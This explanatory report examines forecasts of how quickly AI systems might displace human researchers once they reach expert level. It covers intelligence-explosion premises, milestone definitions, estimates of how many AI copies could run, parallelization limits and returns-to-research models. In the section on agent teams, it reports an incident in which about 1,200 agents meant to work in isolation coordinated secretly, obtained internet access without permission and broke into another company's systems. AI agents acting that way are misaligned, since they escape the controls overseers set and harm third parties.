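# How soon AI systems could displace human researchers after reaching expert level

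## What does it mean for AI to reach expert level and then displace human researchers?

AI companies already use their systems to do part of their AI research. Some forecasters expect these systems to match the best human researchers and then, within a few years or even a few months, to outperform human organisations, first in AI research and later in science, industry and strategy. AI reaches expert level when a system can do a top researcher's job. It displaces human researchers when large groups of AI systems outdo any human organisation in research and planning, so that human effort no longer adds much. When AI reaches expert level is a separate question from how soon displacement follows, so someone who puts expert-level AI in 2045 may still expect displacement within months of it.

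The idea is about as old as the computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), Turing imagined machines that learn from experience and in time overtake people's "feeble powers". I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Ray Solomonoff, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil later modelled this feedback loop mathematically, as Ord recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Tom Davidson's 2023 framework for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, mainly estimated the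 time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson discussed the next step, to superintelligence, only briefly, and his best guess was that it would take less than a year.

### The argument in six premises

The modern version of the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems come to match the best human researchers at AI research.
2. They work faster than people do, and their owners have enough chips to run a great many copies.
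3. The copies improve AI itself, so each generation helps to build a better one.
4. These gains outrun whatever slows research down: ideas that get harder to find, limited computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and experiments that take a long time to run.
5. The resulting systems also lead outside AI research, in other sciences, in industry and in strategy.
6. Nobody stops the process or slows it much.

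Good started from a machine that surpasses everyone at everything. The first premise above requires only that the system be good at AI research. This weaker premise is easier to satisfy, but it makes the conclusion harder to establish, because the fifth premise must now extend the argument from AI research to all other fields.

The premises can fail separately. If the fourth fails, automation speeds up AI research only temporarily. AI companies stop needing human researchers if the fifth fails, but pharmaceutical firms and military general staffs continue much as before. Each premise can also hold in part. For example, a bottleneck that halves the speed of research lengthens the transition without preventing it.

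Experts disagree about how far the loop would run. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of AI company staff, academics, officials and forecasters. Participants with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other a slower rise that levels off much earlier. Both camps accepted that an intelligence explosion is possible. According to the report, the camps hold different assumptions about how AI research works, so they may interpret the same new data differently.

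Forecasters tend to assume the sixth premise rather than argue for it. The scenario in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) excludes any pause to understand new developments, check safety or assess legal risk. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, said in a 2026 update that its forecasts are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies intervene to slow progress, the published figures will therefore be too short.

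### Where AI progress comes from

Developers train an AI model by running a learning algorithm over large amounts of data on many chips. They can get a better model by using more computing power ("compute") or by improving the software. Forethought counts every source of progress other than extra compute as software: algorithms, data, later fine-tuning, and techniques that let a finished model reason for longer or use tools. Forethought assumes that compute and software have each contributed about half of recent progress.

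Software improvements come largely from experiments, and experiments need chips too. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes a typical month at an AI company. Most of the compute goes into one big training run. Research teams share the rest, and each team does roughly one small training run a week, plus even smaller runs to debug its code. Ideas that work at a tiny scale are tested at a larger one, and the few that keep working go into the big run. The compute that the teams share is experiment compute, which excludes compute for the final training run and for running AI workers.

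Humans do two kinds of work in this cycle. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep them from crashing and fix bugs. Research scientists decide which experiments to run and interpret surprising results. Forecasters call skill at these judgments "research taste", and much of the disagreement about speed is about how soon AI systems will acquire it.

Forecasters use effective compute to measure hardware and software progress on one scale. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. Suppose a company trained one model with 1 unit of compute in 2020 and another with 100 units in 2025, by which time better algorithms had made each unit ten times as effective. Its effective compute rose from 1 to 100 × 10 = 1,000. If the company had used only 1 unit in 2025, its effective compute would still have risen tenfold through software alone.

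That last case, pushed much further, is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improving AI software greatly accelerates AI progress while the stock of chips stays fixed. Forecasters single it out because a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once, whereas a better chip design has to wait for factories. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual delay for hardware at years.

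Effective compute is less well defined than the arithmetic suggests. Saying that software has become ten times as efficient means that a company can reach the same ability with a tenth of the training compute, which depends on how "the same ability" is measured. The AI Futures Project makes this point about its own model and adds that the idea of a single number for training compute that determines capability looks "increasingly fraught". Chan and colleagues have a related worry that nobody knows how to compare software advances that reduce the compute needed for an existing ability with those that create a new one. There is therefore no agreed way to translate a thousandfold rise in effective compute into research skill.

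### Why AI research may be automated early

Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over. The work is mostly digital. An AI experiment is a computer program, so an AI agent can change the code, run it and read the score, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Many of the goals are measurable, such as a faster training run or a higher test result, so developers can train a system to pursue them. The work also takes place inside the companies that build the systems, which have unmatched records of how their own researchers work and a strong commercial reason to automate that work.

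Toner and colleagues add that company researchers know their models' weaknesses and can choose tasks that suit the models. At the workshop, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new training environments, far more than one person could have built.

The case for AI displacing human researchers is stronger in engineering than in science, because a program either passes its tests or fails them, while it may take a year to learn whether a line of research was worth pursuing, and even then people disagree. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to take over coding and running experiments before it takes over choosing them, and they acknowledge that closing the gap may require new training methods. For this reason, the forecasting literature has separate milestones for the two skills.

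### Four milestones and a near-equivalent

The first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Such a company might still lose a good deal by laying off its engineers, but it would lose more by giving up the AI.

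A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including the parts that require research taste, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland's original definition required that an AI company be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best of those researchers. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) dropped both 30-fold requirements. It requires a SAR to qualify as an AC and, using 1% of the company's compute, to match the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as good as the company's best researcher.

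Forethought uses a near-equivalent called ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation). In its working example, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and each thinks at 30 times human speed, giving 30 × 30 = 900 times as much research labour. Forethought expects a far smaller increase in the speed of progress, because the labour still has to share the same chips. The systems are only as capable as the people they replace, whereas every copy of a SAR is as good as the best researcher. Forethought therefore ranks ASARA below the SAR of *AI 2027*, and probably closer to that scenario's superhuman coder, which equals top humans at coding but has weaker research taste.

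The AI Futures Project defines Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) as AI that matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, in fields such as law and chemistry as well as AI research. Its practical test is hypothetical: the system arrives in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The system passes if it could fully automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely, though not necessarily all of them at once. This test looks easier to meet than the definition, because most remote jobs do not require a top expert.

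Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project defines "much better" as a gap between the AI and the best human that is twice the gap between the best human and the median professional.

In theory, a SAR makes human AI researchers unnecessary. Human organisations in general lose their advantage later, around TED-AI or between TED-AI and superintelligence. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra distinguishes three things "unnecessary" can mean within a single field. AI is adequate when it can make any progress with no humans present. It reaches parity when removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people, which is the AC test applied to a whole field. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would speed the work up. AI has already reached supremacy in chess, where a human partner only slows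 the program down. Cotra warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

### When the clock starts and stops

Forecasts of the transition differ partly because they measure different intervals, so two people can cite different durations without disagreeing. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, suppose that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Their median dates are then July 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), November 2027 for an AI vastly better than the best human AI researcher, and April 2028 for superintelligence. On these dates, the transition takes thirteen months from superhuman coder to superintelligence, nine months from SAR to superintelligence, or four months from SAR to the vastly better AI researcher.

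Between forecasts the mismatch is wider:

| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson for Open Philanthropy | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value | AI could readily automate 100% of them |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence |
| Forethought | A company deploys ASARA | No fixed milestone; the result is how many years of progress fit into one year |
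| AI Futures Project | AC | TED-AI or superintelligence |
| Cotra on Planned Obsolescence | Parity in AI research | Supremacy in AI research |

The period Davidson's model covers ends at roughly the point where Forethought's begins. A reader could therefore accept both the model's median of about three years for the general economy and a forecast of one year from ASARA onwards, and add them together after allowing for some overlap.

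The date when the transition starts is separate from how long it lasts, and the AI Futures Project has revised the two for different reasons. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had, mostly because the forecasters expected less help from AI before then. The new model also lengthened the transition afterwards, mainly because of a new estimate of how fast AI systems gain research taste. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had moved the median date for full automation of coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

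Some forecasts link the date when AI reaches expert level to how long the transition takes afterwards. In the AI Futures Model, early arrival tends to go with a fast transition, since assumptions that make AI more useful to researchers before the AC also make it more useful afterwards. Kokotajlo is unsure that this is right, because if expert-level AI comes late, companies will by then have built up vast amounts of compute, and the first systems to reach that level could run on all of it. The transition might then be extremely fast.

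## Why might many AI researchers outperform a human research organisation?

A company whose AI systems reach expert level can run as many of them as its chips allow. Forecasts of rapid displacement depend heavily on the number of AI researchers, because a single AI equal to the best human researcher would add only as much as one more top researcher.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could surpass people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer, so it can do intellectual work that is beyond people in practice. A company running many fast copies of an expert-level system would gain in speed and numbers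 straight away, but in quality only once the copies' research had produced a better system.

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, describes a similar route for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. Developers copy a trained system, the copies cooperate and learn from one another much as people pass on a culture, and they then improve the process that trains their successors. Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* adds that developers who train many AIs together may face a trade-off between making each AI more intelligent and running more copies so that the AIs learn to cooperate on a larger scale.

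### What copies have that employees lack

Hiring is slow, and outstanding researchers are scarce. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025), a post on the Alignment Forum, imagines a future AI company with about 4,000 researchers and engineers. After several years of aggressive recruitment, it employs perhaps a fifth of the thousand best people in the field, and most of the rest of its staff resemble typical tech employees. A company with expert-level AI can instead copy its best AI worker. Chan and colleagues suggest that this could matter more than a comparison of headcounts would show, because even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

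Copies can also work faster than humans. Bostrom points out that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, but forecasters assume much lower speeds for a whole AI researcher. *Slow corporations* assumes 50 times human speed. Working around the clock instead of eight hours a day accounts for a factor of 3, and quicker thinking and better coordination account for the remaining factor of about 17.

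New employees need years of education and then time to learn how their organisation works, while a new copy of an AI system can start with everything its predecessors knew. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes how identical copies could also learn in a way people cannot, by pooling the adjustments that training makes to their neural networks. Each copy would then learn from what all the others have tried. The report cautions that a record of someone else's decisions is sometimes not enough to learn how to make good ones.

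In a large human organisation, a chief executive hears from most employees only through layers of managers. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could, in a fairly literal sense, talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for those layers. They reserve the word "superintelligence" for systems that reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. This standard is higher than the AI Futures Project's, which compares an AI with the best individual. An AI research staff could meet the higher standard in AI research and still fall short of it in business or military strategy.

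### How many copies could one company run?

The number of AI workers a developer can run equals the computing power it has for running models divided by the computing power each worker uses. Both published calculations measure computing power in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an October 2025 calculation by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates OpenAI's daily token total from its chips and from usage. OpenAI then had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for roughly 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5, its leading model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The usage estimate starts with about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each,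 or 16 trillion tokens. Customers who reach the model through their own software add another quarter, bringing the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two approaches to get a median of 19 trillion.

The next step is to estimate how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would equal a day's work by about 80 million workers. But a GPT-5 token may accomplish less than a token of human thought, so Epoch AI also looked at software tasks that take people an hour. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on these. At 800,000 to 8 million tokens per eight-hour day, OpenAI could run only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining both methods, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

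Chan and colleagues apply the same method to AI research. They assume that OpenAI can generate 10¹³ tokens a day and that a researcher-day takes 5 × 10⁵ tokens. The second figure is the average that models produced in runs of up to eight hours on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction in the tokens per researcher-day, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ.

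| Source | What stands for a day's work | Tokens per worker per day | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Human thinking speed | 240,000 | About 80 million |
| Chan and colleagues | Models' output on AI research problems | 500,000 | 20 million |
| Epoch AI | GPT-5's output on software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Epoch AI | Computing power of a human brain | Not used | About 100,000 |

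The answer depends most on the number of tokens in a workday. Epoch AI's two methods of estimating this number differ by a factor of up to 33, whereas its chip-based estimate of the daily token supply spans a factor of 10. The lowest figure in the table, about a seventieth of Epoch AI's median, comes from dividing OpenAI's computing power by the 10¹⁵ operations per second that a human brain may perform.

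Even the RE-Bench figure matches people and models by time spent, which does not guarantee equal results. In METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours per problem. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 they scored twice as high as the best agent. Today's models are much stronger than the ones METR tested, but nobody has measured how many tokens a system capable of a top researcher's job would need to do a day of that researcher's work.

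Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as current ones. If the first such system needs 100 times as much computing for a day's work, there would be 200,000 AI researchers rather than 20 million. The shortage would probably be temporary. According to a September 2026 measurement in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, the hundredfold excess would disappear in under two years. But prices also reflect competition between sellers, and Genewein and colleagues more cautiously estimate that the underlying computing cost falls fourfold a year, in which case it would take over three years. Companies are also buying more chips. Spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

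Both headcounts assume that all of OpenAI's capacity for running models goes to research, but much of it serves customers. A company that kept its products running would have fewer copies for research, though even a tenth of 20 million would be 2 million, far more than the number of people who work in the field.

### Ten workers or one worker ten times as fast

Twenty million copies of an AI researcher would do less than twenty million times the work of one, because some parts of research can't be shared. Suppose a project takes one researcher ten days: two waiting for a training run, three on thinking in which each step depends on the one before, and five on work that other people could share. Ten researchers would cut the shareable work to half a day and finish in 5.5 days. One researcher working ten times as fast would do all the thinking and shareable work in 0.8 days and finish in 2.8,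 since the training run would still take two days.

Computer architects use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a whole task goes when part of it is sped up. If a fraction f of the work goes S times as fast, the whole goes 1 / (1 − f + f/S) times as fast. The gain cannot exceed 1 / (1 − f), however large S becomes. If a tenth of a project can't be divided among workers, a million of them will finish it at most ten times as fast as one would. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the law to science and finds that speeding up 40% of the work 90-fold makes the whole only about 65% faster. He acknowledges that the calculation is simplistic, since it assumes the bottlenecks won't change.

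Workers also duplicate each other's efforts. Economists often describe the combined loss with an exponent, λ, so that N workers do as much as one worker sped up N^λ times, and λ = 1 means no loss. A comment under *Slow corporations* uses 0.4, about the lowest value its writer had come across, which apparently comes from studies of software engineering. At 0.4, ten workers do as much as one worker at 2.5 times the speed. A staff fifty times as large does as much as the original staff at five times the speed, whereas running the original staff fifty times as fast would give fifty times the output.

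With the same exponent, λ = 0.4, the number of copies a company could run matters less than how fast and how good each copy is. Going from 4,000 human researchers to 20 million copies is a 5,000-fold increase, but it multiplies effective labour by only about 30. If the copies cost 100 times as much and the company can run only 200,000, effective labour still rises about fivefold. A hundredfold error in the headcount therefore changes the result about sixfold, whereas a tenfold error in the speed of each copy changes it tenfold.

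The exponent is very uncertain. Chan and colleagues use an average of 1.40, based on historical data from three subfields of AI. At that value, ten researchers would be worth 25, which seems implausibly high, and they list several weaknesses in the data. The estimates use the number of published authors as a stand-in for research labour. They also come from years in which companies were adding compute very quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the added compute.

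*Slow corporations* uses a thought experiment to address the lack of data. In it, an AI company keeps its compute but loses four fifths of its staff, including everyone above the median, and has only a fiftieth of the working time. The post's guess is that progress would be at least ten times slower. It then suggests that the opposite change should matter no less. By the same reasoning, a company with fifty times the workers, all world-class and each fifty times as fast, should improve its algorithms at least ten times as quickly, and the post's best guess is 20 times.

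Commenters raised two objections to this. One argued that the slowed-down company would do badly partly because AI development has adapted to the present mix of people and chips. The company would have 625,000 H100 chips for each researcher, and today's methods offer no good way to use so many. An industry that had always been short of researchers would have automated more of the work and spread its training runs over more chips, so the company's handicap is weak evidence of how much a sudden abundance of labour would help. Another commenter thought a thousand research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and expected a speed-up closer to 10 than 20. Both objections lower the estimate, but neither lowers it enough to keep human researchers competitive.

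### A ceiling on useful workers

Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a company cannot speed up research without limit by adding workers. Models that use an exponent to represent diminishing returns to extra workers imply that it can, however steeply those returns diminish. Trammell sets out the argument formally in a July 2026 paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*.

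Doubling all of a factory's inputs at least doubles its output, but doubling all the inputs to research may produce two copies of the same paper, the second worth almost nothing. Trammell imagines engineers trying to raise the productivity of a robot factory. However many of today's engineers joined the project, they could not double productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once, but someone would have to build it first.

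Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for tools that divide up, coordinate and recombine research work. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents is one example. In the model, effective research input is the smaller of the research effort available and the amount that current tools can handle. Trammell thinks that in the past the tools usually kept up, and the number of researchers was the tighter limit. Automation could soon make the tools the tighter limit instead.

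The outcome depends on how fast the tools improve. If they keep pace with the growing AI workforce, the usual forecasts of an intelligence explosion still hold. If they lag behind the workforce but improve faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Data on how quickly AI algorithms have improved relative to research effort cannot settle which of these is right, because they come from a period when the limit hardly mattered.

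AI research is limited partly by experiments whose steps must happen in order. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but shortening each one requires better technology, such as faster chips. The other limit is coordination, since a million AI researchers are useful only if they can plan work that doesn't overlap, learn from each other's results and combine their findings. Trammell expects AI systems to be much better at this than people, because new copies can start with identical knowledge and read each other's code and experiment logs without any training. That could produce a large one-off gain when AI systems replace human staff. Copies are also unlikely to leave and found a rival company, and in some economic models, avoiding such departures helps progress a great deal.

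Being identical is also a disadvantage, because copies of one model share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have developed more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein working on it than with only Einstein and Niels Bohr. Further training could in time make AI teams more varied than human ones, but that would make the copies somewhat harder to coordinate, and the pooling of raw learning that Genewein and colleagues describe requires copies that are alike. Genewein and colleagues also leave open how much near-identical language models can gain from working together.

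*Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a LessWrong commentary, is more optimistic about coordination. It predicts that AI systems will eventually share complex internal states directly instead of writing messages to each other, and will keep learning as they work. These abilities would probably remove the coordination problem and leave the sequential steps in experiments as the main limit. The commentary does not predict them soon, so they would be little help to the first generation of AI researchers.

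Hardly anyone has studied the limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress, and Trammell proposes to measure it. Researchers could give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model called NanoGPT more efficiently, and see how far each group gets in a fixed time. They could also check whether past improvements to NanoGPT depend on one another. Those that do probably had to come in order, whereas many people could have found the independent ones at once.

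### Experiments with teams of AI agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams on six kinds of task: web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software engineering and command-line work. Agents in a team worked independently, reported to a coordinator, talked to each other as equals, or both reported to a coordinator and talked to each other. The study covered 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, and gave every arrangement the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

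The results depended mostly on the task. A team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts. Teams of agents that talked as equals scored 9.2% higher on web browsing. On planning, where each step constrains the next, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to communication between agents. A single agent has the whole history of the task in one memory, while team members have to condense what they know into short messages, which uses up part of the budget.

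Independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold because individual mistakes passed unchecked into the final answer. When a coordinator checked the work, the figure was 4.4. Adding agents also tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. The statistical model behind these findings explains only a little over a third of the variation in scores, but it correctly predicted the best form of organisation in 87% of the cases that Kim and colleagues had held back for testing.

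These results don't rule out a benefit from using many AI researchers. The experiment gave every arrangement the same budget, so it shows how best to spend a fixed amount of computing. It doesn't show whether a company with spare chips would gain anything from running another thousand agents, even inefficiently. The 45% threshold may also matter little at the frontier of research, where a single agent usually fails. Research probably includes both work that divides easily among agents and work that doesn't. Trying hundreds of variants of an idea divides as easily as financial analysis, while following one difficult argument is more like planning.

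*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests something closer to a workforce of copies, because all the agents in a team run on the same model. Two open models of about 70 billion parameters did best in teams, but beyond a certain team size their accuracy fell sharply on reasoning tasks such as formal logic and abstract algebra. Accuracy held up better in larger teams on tasks that depend more on knowledge. Models with a tenth as many parameters consistently did worse as agents were added. A model seems to need a certain level of ability before its copies can help each other, which is mildly encouraging for teams of expert-level systems. However, the models are old, and the tests consisted of questions with known answers.

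A single AI agent can do some of the work of a team. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) replaced groups of specialised agents with one agent that had a library of skills, and obtained similar performance with much less computing and delay. The single agent performed worse once the library grew past a certain size, mainly because it confused similar skills. Arranging the skills in a hierarchy helped, much as departments help a company.

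The best evidence that AI agents can coordinate in large numbers is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 internal agents to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents instead coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident doesn't show how much more 1,200 agents achieved than 100 would have, which is the comparison needed for Trammell's model.

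### Must advanced intelligence be social?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science* in March, that intelligence has always come from groups. They think the idea of a single giant mind improving itself is "almost certainly wrong". In their account, earlier leaps came from new ways of combining minds: larger groups of primates, then language, then writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economy they helped to run, and the system was in that sense cleverer than the scribe. They expect the next leap to come from societies of AI agents that split into copies, share out a problem and merge when they have solved it.

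Their most direct evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that reason at length before they answer. Evans and colleagues report that both do better on hard problems partly because they stage debates between different perspectives in their own reasoning. By deliberately encouraging these debates, the researchers found that they helped cause the gain in accuracy. No one had trained the models to debate this way, and the behaviour became more common when developers rewarded only correct answers. If a strong model already argues with itself, that may partly explain why adding more agents often helps so little, although neither Evans and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested the connection.

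A society of AI agents could still outdo a human organisation, so social intelligence does not make a fast transition less likely. Evans and colleagues expect people to remain part of these societies, with one person directing many agents or many people and agents working in changing combinations. The experiments on reasoning models do not support that expectation, because the debates inside those models involve no people.

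## Would automated AI research keep accelerating or run into diminishing returns?

A company that replaced a few thousand human researchers with millions of AI systems would get a one-time increase in research speed. Progress would keep accelerating only if those systems improved AI software faster than further improvements became harder to find. Otherwise, research would speed up at first and then slow down as the easy ideas ran out.

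### A toy model of the feedback

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the feedback with an example. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling takes more papers, because the researchers have already used the easiest ideas.

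Suppose each doubling of the workforce takes three times as many papers as the one before. Two researchers then need three months to write the six papers for the second doubling, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18 for the third. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the second takes a month and a half and the third takes just over a month, so progress accelerates.

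Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, so research accelerates if the next doubling requires fewer than twice as many papers as the last. If it requires exactly twice as many, it takes just as long as the last one, and if it requires more, research slows down.

In this example, better software only adds researchers, but real improvements also make each researcher better. Forethought counts a quality improvement as a doubling if it raises the AI workforce's output as much as running twice as many copies would.

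Economists distinguish two kinds of diminishing returns in research, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls "fishing out" and "stepping on toes". Fishing out means that as a field advances, it needs more effort to keep up the same rate of progress. This holds in nearly every field economists have studied, including AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers can't make again: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. Stepping on toes is the loss from many people working at the same time, which the exponent λ measures.

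### The returns to research effort

Forecasters summarise the balance with the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 when each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, and about 1.7 when it takes one and a half times as many.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but the workforce is twice as large, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long. When r = 1, this ratio is 1 and efficiency keeps doubling at a constant rate. Successive doublings take less time when r is above 1 and more time when r is below 1.

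Most published models use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, software quality A improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a constant human workforce, E is fixed and the growth rate of A falls steadily as A rises. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that estimates from past AI progress agree with this: without further feedback loops, progress does not sustain its own acceleration.

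Full automation adds such a loop. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E grows in proportion to A, because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if λ > β, which is equivalent to r > 1 because r = λ/β.

### A worked example

Suppose AI has just taken over all AI research, the stock of chips is fixed, and working in parallel doesn't make each researcher less productive (λ = 1). Software efficiency initially doubles every six months, which is Forethought's estimate of the recent pace. The estimate is a compromise between about eight months for the efficiency of training language models to double and about four months for the cost of running them to halve. Doubling every six months is a continuous growth rate of g0 = ln 2 / 0.5 ≈ 1.39 a year.

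Write φ for 1 − 1/r. The growth rate is proportional to A^φ, so whenever A rises by 1%, the growth rate rises by φ%. Solving for the growth rate after t years gives

g(t) = g0 / (1 − φ × g0 × t)

With r = 1.5, φ is one third and the denominator is 1 − 0.46t, which falls to 0.1 after about 1.9 years. By then the pace is ten times what it was at the start, and software is a thousand times as efficient. With r = 0.8, φ is −0.25 and the denominator grows, reaching 1.69 after two years. The pace is then about 59% of its starting value, and software is about 8 times as efficient as at the start, compared with 16 times if the pace had stayed constant.

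| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Pace after one year | Time until the pace is tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 0.4 times the start | Never |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 0.7 times | Never |
| 1 | The same | Unchanged | Never |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 1.3 times | 3.9 years |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 1.9 times | 1.9 years |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 2.9 times | 1.4 years |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 13 times | 1 year |

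If r is slightly above 1, progress accelerates, but not enough for a fast transition. At r = 1.2, the pace after a year is almost the same as at r = 1.

The speed of the acceleration also depends on λ. If parallel work is inefficient, φ in the formula becomes λφ, and reaching a tenfold pace takes 1/λ times as long. With λ = 0.4, the low value from studies of software engineering, the time at r = 1.5 rises from 1.9 years to 4.9. Two forecasters who agree on r could therefore still disagree by years about how long the transition takes.

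The starting pace matters just as much. The example starts at roughly the pace of human research, but a huge AI workforce would raise that pace before any feedback began. Forethought's rough guess is that software efficiency would then double every month or two. If it doubled every month, all the times in the table would be a sixth as long, and at r = 1.5 the pace would rise a further tenfold in about four months.

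If automated research starts at a high enough pace, it could produce large gains quickly even without r above 1. In one Forethought example with r = 0.7, the first doubling takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in less than a year. Forethought thought this might be similar to the yearly improvement in the best AI systems in 2025, including gains from more and better chips. Systems already as good as expert researchers would be making these gains, so human researchers could fall far behind even as progress slowed.

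### Why the growth rate would not become infinite

With r = 1.5, the denominator in the formula reaches zero after about 2.2 years and the growth rate becomes infinite. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will happen. The formula may describe part of the process well and then fail, as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish until they run out of food. Progress could stop when the algorithms are the best possible for the available chips. It could also stop much earlier, because some domains lack training data or the first systems had weaknesses that their successors inherited.

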